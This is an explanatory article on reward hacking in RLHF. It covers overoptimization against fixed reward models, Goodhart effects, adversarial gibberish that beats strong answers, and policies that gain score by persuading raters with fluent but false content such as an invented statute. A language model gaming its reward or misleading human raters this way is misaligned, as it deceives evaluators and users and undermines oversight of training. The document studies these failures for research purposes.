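# Exploiting Learned Reward Models versus Persuading Human Raters

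## What scores a model's answers during feedback training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. People compare answers, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that this network predicts people will prefer. Developers use RLHF because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as clarity or a fitting tone, are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as one part of post-training, the techniques that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

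A model trained for high scores can get scores it does not deserve in two ways. Training may find an answer that the scoring network badly overrates, although any person could see what is wrong with it. This resembles an adversarial example, which is an input, found by search, that makes a learned system give a badly wrong output. Training may also find an answer that people overrate because it sounds confident, flatters them or hides its mistake well. This resembles persuasion, but only in the sense that the answer's content or wording changes a person's verdict, whether or not anything intended it to. Telling the two apart requires knowing what scores the answers at each step.

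### One training cycle

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible answers. A *rater* is a person, either a paid annotator or a user of the product, whose judgment of an answer is used in training.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) documents the whole cycle for one example, a model trained to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Raters read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The team gathered about 65,000 of these comparisons.

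The second step turns those choices into a *reward model*. The team took a copy of the language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the network until the numbers predicted the raters' choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links numbers to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

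The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A - r_B$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, 88% by two points, and 95% by three.

Training the reward model minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ for each comparison. The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the rater's choice two points above the rejected answer and 2.13 when it scores it two points below, so pairs in the wrong order change the weights most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on score differences.

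The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A raw score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that even the formula is optional, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order for the training that follows.

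On news articles, which its training data did not include, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with raters' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). But the team also had people make small edits that improved a summary. When these edits made the summary shorter, a separate group of people chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was more biased towards long summaries than the raters were.

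In the third step the policy writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. No rater reads these answers. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from each score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the starting policy gave it. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty lowers its score by $2.3\beta$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. The developers choose $\beta$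 to set how strongly that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the ones on which the reward model trained. The penalty depends only on the size of a change, so it lowers the score as much for an improvement as for an equally large change for the worse.

The developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and start again. Until they do, the policy trains against a *fixed reward model*, whose weights do not change.

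Scores can also come from other sources. *User feedback* is a reaction from someone using the product, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. An *AI judge* is a language model that developers prompt to grade answers, often with written criteria. An *automatic check* is a program that tests an answer against a fixed standard, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or by running code. Companies mix these sources, and some training uses no separate reward model. Lambert explains that direct preference optimization, for example, updates the policy directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

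### Three rewards and two errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), which studies whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, distinguishes three meanings of "reward". *True quality*, $R^*$, is how good an answer is by the standard the developer cares about, such as correctness. The *human verdict*, $R_{\text{human}}$, is the score a rater gives under real conditions of time and information. The *training reward*, $R_{\text{train}}$, is the score the training algorithm raises, usually a reward model's output. Training uses the third because it is cheaper. Establishing true quality typically takes several experts with no time limit, and even hurried human verdicts are too expensive to buy for every answer a policy produces in training.

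Much research uses only two quantities, the reward model's score and a true reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, assumes a true reward that "mirrors human preference". On that assumption raters cannot be wrong, so every failure is by definition a failure of the reward model. This may be harmless when the task is to write a poem that people like, but it is unsuitable when the task is to write a computer program, because a rater can approve a program that does not work.

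*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the reward model, which approximates human preferences, from the ground truth, which stays unobserved. The survey adds that pooling comparisons from many raters yields one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers, not a neutral human preference. "The human verdict" therefore always comes from a particular pool of people working under particular conditions.

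Rewards need a common scale before one can be subtracted from another. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the training reward on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from the new answer's score, then put the difference through the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would pick the new answer over the reference.

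The other two rewards fit the same scale. The human verdict becomes the share of raters who do pick the new answer over the reference, and true quality becomes the share of experts who would pick it if they had unlimited time and applied the developer's standard without error. On all three, 0.5 means "as good as the reference". (Real experts make mistakes too, so any measured $R^*$ is an estimate.)

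Now add the human verdict to the gap between training reward and true quality, and subtract it again:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R^* = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}}) + (R_{\text{human}} - R^*)$$

The first bracket is the *reward-model error*, the mistakes the reward model makes in predicting the raters' judgments. The second is the *rater error*, the mistakes raters make in judging the answer.

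An answer's training reward differs from its true quality by the raters' error in judging the answer plus the reward model's error in predicting their verdict. This is true by definition and predicts nothing. Either error can be negative, so the two can cancel. If raters overrate an answer by 0.4 and the reward model puts their verdict 0.4 too low, the training reward equals the true quality by luck.

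### Three invented answers

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what a clause in a rental contract means. One possible answer explains the clause correctly in rather dull prose. Another hardly addresses the clause and strings together stock phrases that the reward model happens to score very highly. A third is fluent but wrong, and cites a statute that does not exist.

| Answer | True quality $R^*$ | Human verdict $R_{\text{human}}$ | Training reward $R_{\text{train}}$ | Reward-model error | Rater error |
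|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Stock phrases | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | +0.65 | 0 |
| Fake statute | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 |

The training algorithm uses only the training reward, and both bad answers score higher than the accurate one in that column. How much this matters depends on the KL penalty. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. In that policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{R_{\text{train}}/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

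Suppose the starting policy gives the accurate answer 90% of the time and each bad answer 5% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Training multiplies the odds of the stock-phrase answer relative to the accurate one by $e^5$, about 148, and the odds of the fake-statute answer by $e^4$, about 55. The probability of the accurate answer drops from 90% to 8%.

A reward model can look accurate until optimization exposes its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case in which the worst of three outputs has the highest reward but a starting probability of only 2%. Reward and quality still correlate positively over the starting policy's outputs, and the problem appears once optimization moves probability onto the rare output.

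Suppose the developers now do the sensible thing and ask fresh raters about the new policy's answers. For the stock phrases, the reward model predicted that 95% of raters would choose the answer over the reference, and 30% do. That is a glaring miss, and retraining the reward model on the new labels brings the score down to 0.3. For the fake statute, the reward model predicted 90%, and 90% of raters choose it. The fresh labels confirm the score, because the reward model was right about the raters all along. Running the training again from the same starting policy, against the repaired reward model, gives the last row here:

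| Policy | Accurate | Stock phrases | Fake statute | Average training reward | Average human verdict | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| After training | 8% | 67% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| After the repair | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The repair makes training reward and human verdict agree exactly, but it also triples the share of answers that cite the fake statute. The average human verdict rises from 0.69 to 0.85, so developers who followed only average reward and average verdict would conclude that the second run had gone well, even though true quality is far below its level before any training.

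The size of these effects follows from invented numbers, and a larger $\beta$ would shrink them. Whatever the numbers, a check that compares the training reward with new verdicts from the same kind of rater measures only reward-model error. It misses the fake statute, which someone would have to look up to detect.

Both errors appear in the summarization work. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies increasingly hard against an early reward model and asked raters to judge the results. Raters liked the results more at first, but their preferences then diverged from the reward model's predictions. Fresh labels were enough to reveal the divergence.

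An earlier project had a problem with its human raters, who thought highly of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor and tended to like text copied from the original. The researchers noticed only because they had their own view of what a good summary was. Stiennon and colleagues responded by writing detailed instructions for their raters, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Their raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

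When the training reward exceeds true quality, both the remedy and the harm depend on which of the two errors the policy exploited. ("Exploit" here means only that the policy gains score from the error.) More labels from the same raters would correct the score of the stock phrases but reinforce the score of the fake statute. The harm differs because, as Wen and colleagues point out, people can reject a bad output once they recognize it as bad. The tenant will probably dismiss a paragraph of stock phrases and ask again, but may well quote the fake statute to the landlord.

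## How does optimizing against a fixed reward model go wrong?

In the rental example, the overrated answer was in a list of three, with its score shown. Real training starts without such a list, so the training loop has to come across the answers that the reward model overrates. It does this without explicitly searching for mistakes.

Each update makes the answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so it contains more of whatever raised scores in the previous one. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates long answers, as the one built by Stiennon and colleagues did. The longer of two equally good answers then scores higher, and training reinforces it. Soon the typical answer is as long as the longest answers used to be, and the longest ones are longer than anything in the first batch. After enough updates,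 the policy may write answers of a length that rarely occurs in the reward model's training data.

The reward model will overrate some of these unfamiliar answers and underrate others, and nobody knows in advance which. Because training favors high scores, the policy learns to give the overrated answers more often and stops giving the underrated ones. The errors could therefore average zero over all possible answers and still be large and positive over the answers the policy ends up giving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a drift into regions that the training data barely covers, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

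This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law covers several different effects, and two of them matter here because they predict different things about true quality. (In this part of the story, "true quality" means whatever the reward model was supposed to predict. Mistakes by the raters come later.)

### Selection on noise and failure on unfamiliar answers

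Even a reward model without any systematic fault disappoints under selection. Let $X$ be an answer's true quality, and let its score be $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $Z$ is random noise that has nothing to do with quality. An answer can score highly by being good or by being lucky, and the top scorers are usually a bit of both. If $X$ and $Z$ both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, then an answer with the score $s$ has an expected quality of

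$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this formula and calls the effect *regressional Goodhart*. If the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of the noise is 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, and an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points better. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, the answer is only 1 point better on average. The score therefore overstates the gain in quality. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means a better answer on average, and more optimization still improves quality.

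In *extremal Goodhart*, the reward model fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra length stops helping at some point. They report seeing policies write very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

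True quality can fall only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are worse than lower-scoring ones. Normally distributed noise weakens the link between score and quality but never reverses it. A feature such as length can reverse it, because the score keeps rising with length after quality has begun to drop. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, so they concluded that something other than well-behaved noise was involved, and they expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause.

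*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) qualifies that argument. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the reward model's error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, while quality has a much lighter one, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error and carries no information about quality. As selection gets stricter, expected quality falls back to the starting policy's average. It cannot fall below that average, because a good answer always needs less upward error than a bad one to reach a given score. Independent errors can therefore undo the gains of optimization, but the policy can end up worse than it started only if the error depends on the kind of answer.

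Heavy tails would also make the KL penalty ineffective. By giving a rare answer with an enormous score slightly more often, a policy could raise the average reward arbitrarily high while adding almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring sequences, but those they found were so improbable that a policy using the best of them 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points of reward while adding 13.35 units of KL divergence. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues warn that the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, in which case their guarantee for light tails does not apply.

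### The test with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues tested this drift with human raters. They optimized policies against an early reward model with increasing strength, which they set through the KL penalty, and the raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references.

The raters' preference rose at first, then fell short of the reward model's predictions. Under the strongest optimization, the predictions were anti-correlated with the raters' actual preference, so a higher predicted preference went with a lower actual one.

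One summary from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a password on a work computer got nearly the same template, misspellings included, and most of the summaries ended by begging for help. They kept the rough gist of each post, but the raters didn't think they were good summaries. The training reward had risen while human ratings fell, and the gap between the two was reward-model error.

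The begging may come from a weakness in the reward model. In a separate test, the team took reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, although the posters there are not asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters ranked the original summary above the altered one only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Posters on many other forums in the data do want advice, so good summaries in training probably often ended with a question like this. The policy with the broken template was trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so it may have exploited the same weakness.

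The same project also offers weaker evidence of drift. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs from a policy before reinforcement learning and on 62.3% of pairs from a policy after it. However, the raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the later summaries may have been harder to tell apart.

### Two laws for the rise and fall

The human experiment measured the curve at only a handful of points. Fitting an equation to it takes far more measurements, and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for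 validation and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score along the way.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy's favorite is the one that counts. No weights change, but the selected answers still follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary answers, and the KL divergence between the two has a simple formula:

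$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance from the starting policy, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues link $a$ to selection on noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They link $b$ mostly to failure on unfamiliar answers. They chose the best-of-n law after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so its fit above $n = 1{,}000$ tested a prediction.

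With the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the curve for the best-of-n law peaks at $d = 2.5$, where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero.

| Answers drawn ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen draws per prompt achieve almost four fifths of the maximum gain in gold score, and going from 1,400 draws to 60,000 lowers the score slightly. The gold score would return to zero only at $d = 5$, which takes about 200 billion draws per prompt. With these coefficients, best-of-n sampling becomes too expensive long before it seriously reduces the gold score.

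Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because every update starts from the policy the previous one left. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The broken summaries of Stiennon and colleagues came from a KL divergence of 250, which best-of-n sampling would need about $10^{109}$ draws to reach. Under the reinforcement learning law, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If we again make up values, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, or a KL divergence of 20.

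These distances are not directly comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed something similar with human raters, who judged summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, even though the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from its starting point.

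As the proxy's parameter count grows, $b$ shrinks smoothly and the gold score peaks higher. More data also helps, but proxies of any size hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial gain, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once brought none.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one was no better at finding the proxy's mistakes, though one would expect it to be. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same. They acknowledge that two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general claim.

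At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may depend on their settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

Their law also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. If the developers split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$. The gain comes entirely from the $b$ term, so new reward models reduce failures on unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant across rounds. Wang and colleagues cite later work by Wolf and others in which the benefit shrank over successive rounds.

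### What a gold model cannot measure

This design treats the gold model's score as both the human verdict and true quality, so rater error is zero by construction and the whole gap between training reward and true quality is reward-model error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They say their setting does not capture the overoptimization that would result when labelers choose an option that only appears to match what they want.

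The gold model learned from human comparisons. If the raters tended to fall for invented statutes, the gold model may well score them highly, and a policy that learns to invent them would appear on the *rising* part of the curve. The laws describe how far a policy can be optimized before its gold score starts to fall, regardless of how accurate the gold model is.

A second gap is that the laws might break down for policies that can actively manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues warned of this and considered their own models too weak to do it. Their experiments used relatives of GPT-3, so applying the laws to current systems is a long extrapolation.

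The basic curve has nevertheless turned up in many other settings. Wang and colleagues report that direct preference optimization shows the same decline at high KL divergence, even though it trains no separate reward model, and that the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. But a flawed score does not always lead to a decline. Quality keeps rising in the toy model with normal noise, and in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues for independent errors with light tails. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the eventual fall a "structural guarantee" for any flawed scoring system. The experiments support the weaker claim that actual reward models seldom have errors this harmless.

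### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for it. That left developers without an answer to a practical question: if they buy ten times as many labels, how much further can they safely optimize? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

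$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow.

The reasoning starts from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can in effect pick the best of about $e^K$ candidates, which gives a gain of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and about all the others the data contain no information. However large the KL budget, the policy can do no better than to pick the best of the answers that the data cover, and that caps the gain at around $\sqrt{2 \log M}$. (The full result multiplies $M$ by the share of answers that suit a given prompt.)

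The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. A smaller budget misses some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The gain also grows slowly with more data. By the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, and doubling the gain requires $M^4$ comparisons instead of $M$.

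The theory explains why true reward stops rising but not why it then falls. Its best possible proxy gives every answer outside the data the average score, so optimizing beyond the useful KL budget brings no benefit but does no harm. A trained neural network instead extrapolates and gives some unfamiliar answers very high scores without evidence. Further optimization then selects those answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. When the team made the labels noisy,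 $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. These results are strong evidence that returns diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The experiment also did not train a policy. It used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of answers that the starting policy had already written, so no policy went beyond those answers. The labels again came from a gold model. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as next steps.

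### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Drift is a reason to distrust that accuracy, because the fixed set contains none of the answers the policy will write later. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026). Their reward models were language models that read two stories and wrote which was better. One kind named the winner directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The team trained both kinds, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator. They then used each reward model to train a policy to write stories. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the reward model picked one, and training moved the policy towards it.

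The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed set at every size, but training against them usually gave worse results. In seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against judges that answered directly reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator.

One pair of runs shows how misleading a judge's accuracy on the fixed set can be. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold evaluator on 60.0% of the fixed pairs before its training and on 83.2% afterwards. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points. By step 460 it had dropped to 501, while the policy that learned from the untrained judge stood at 542. The judge's gain of more than 20 points in accuracy led to a much higher peak but a slightly worse result at the end of policy training. In a separate experiment, reasoning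 judges from the middle of their own training sometimes produced better policies than the more accurate final judges.

Among the judges that answered directly, larger ones trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Gao and colleagues had also found that size helped.

These results do not show that written reasoning harms a judge, because the judges that reasoned in writing were also trained by a different method, and either difference could explain the results. The ratings also depend on a single gold evaluator, which was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. It is unknown how well this evaluator judges stories that a policy has written under heavy optimization, and a limited follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

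## How far does this resemble a search for adversarial examples?

Researchers used optimization to find mistakes in neural networks years before reward models were used to train chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a label they chose. The changes were almost invisible, yet the network labeled every altered photograph in one randomly chosen set an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples.

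Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes found by search. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits almost unreadable to people, but much smaller changes found by search reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Now shift every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the total rises by

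$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of these values, with an invented average weight size of 0.01. Shifting every value by $\epsilon = 0.007$ in the direction that increases the sum raises it by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically change the sum by about 0.03.

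Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their method computes the *gradient*, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the classifier's answer worse, and then changes every pixel by one small step in that direction. One such step made a digit classifier misread 89.4% of its test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

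In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that a classifier fooled by adversarial examples has learned something true but fragile. They took small photographs in ten classes and picked a new class at random for each one. Then they altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained classifier assigned it the new class, and relabeled it to match. To a person, most of the resulting dataset looks mislabeled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary, unaltered photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognize the class. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features*, and they concede that adversarial examples can have other causes too.

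Length works much like a non-robust feature in a reward model, because it stops predicting quality once training makes answers longer to raise the score. But people can easily see extra length, unlike the pixel changes in adversarial images.

### The comparison with policy training

| | Attack on an image classifier | Training a policy against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Weights stay fixed | Weights stay fixed until the developers retrain |
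| Information used | Usually the gradient | Only the score |
| Limit on the search | The change must be too small to notice | The KL penalty, if there is one |
| What the search changes | One input | The policy's weights, and so its answers to all prompts |
| What counts as success | A wrong output | A high score, deserved or not |

Both searches benefit from a target that stays the same and can score as many inputs as the budget allows. Neither requires knowing why the target makes mistakes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats the policy in RLHF as an adversary that adapts to the reward model. The paper's attacks edit a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one, scoring up to 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps. That can mean about 131,000 scored versions of one text, far more than a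 rater could read. Attacks with smaller budgets made the models look more robust than they were.

Policy training is a less efficient search because it lacks the gradient of the score. Each score applies to a whole answer and doesn't show which word to change, so the training algorithm has to work that out from many samples.

The search also has to find something that works on more than one prompt. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution to a math problem. The researchers optimized strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to raise the scores of eight solutions, then appended the strings to solutions of eight new problems. For one of the reward models, the high scores did not carry over. A policy that constantly faces new prompts gains little from such a weakness. A habit such as adding headings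 to everything is much easier to learn, because it can raise the score on thousands of prompts.

The last row of the table probably matters most. An attacker discards every input that the target judges correctly, but policy training reinforces a real improvement as much as a trick that raises the score by the same amount. How bad the results are therefore depends on whether real improvements or tricks are easier to find.

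### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Reward models can give very high scores to text that no person would approve. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, ran two versions of an automated search against an open reward model that ranked first on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark. The search used only the reward model's scores. It produced repeated scraps of code and of words from several languages that did not answer anything.

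| Text scored by the top-ranked reward model | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers from GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the first search | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second search | +43.78 | 100% |

The second search beats GPT-5 by an average of 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size predicts odds of more than 200 billion to one that raters would choose the gibberish.

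The reward model gives random tokens low scores, so it doesn't overrate everything strange. Before any optimization, the second search's outputs averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer. As with image classifiers, the inputs that the model overrates are rare, so random sampling usually misses them, but a search guided by scores finds them. Zhang and colleagues had similar success against a reward model built on a different language model.

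The result shows that a leading reward model can fail completely, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find the failure. The search was designed to leave natural language and had no KL penalty. A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how much the missing penalty matters. Suppose the starting policy would give each token of a gibberish string a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always answered with one such string, 2,048 tokens long, would have a KL divergence of about 14,000. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty would be about 700 points, compared with a reward gain of 26. The gain would exceed the penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.002.

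Even without a penalty, the policy learns only from answers it produces, and a fluent model hardly ever produces strings like these. The broken summaries that Stiennon and colleagues got from very strong optimization are somewhere between such gibberish and fluent text.

### The milder exploits of ordinary training

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared ordinary overoptimization with a deliberate attack. To produce overoptimization, they trained a policy against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. For the attack, they trained a policy to write answers that the target reward model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. They did this for three leading reward models and counted a success when the target scored the policy's answer above an alternative that people preferred.

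Four human annotators judged that the attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model, while ordinary overoptimization succeeded in only 18% to 24%. The overtrained policies often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. This comparison covered only 50 samples per method, but the small sample can't explain such a wide gap.

Small quirks can still become very common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to be a helpful assistant, and about half of its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Their summarization policy wrote summaries twice as long as before. It also copied more of the original post, doubling the number of characters that a summary shared with the post in the same order, with gaps allowed.

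People often like lists and thorough answers, so these habits exaggerate something that raters do reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured this exaggeration in reward models and AI judges. The models and judges preferred the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time. Across all the biases in the study, which also included length, jargon and vagueness, their preference conflicted with that of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. That is a high error rate, but they still agreed with people in about 60% of cases.

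Besides making exploits milder, the KL penalty and the fluent starting point may therefore remove those that a rater would notice at once. Answers that are merely too long or too polished would survive, and these are the exploits most likely to win a rater's approval as well. If so, the usual safeguards against adversarial gibberish push the policy towards exploits that also work on people. None of these experiments tested that directly.

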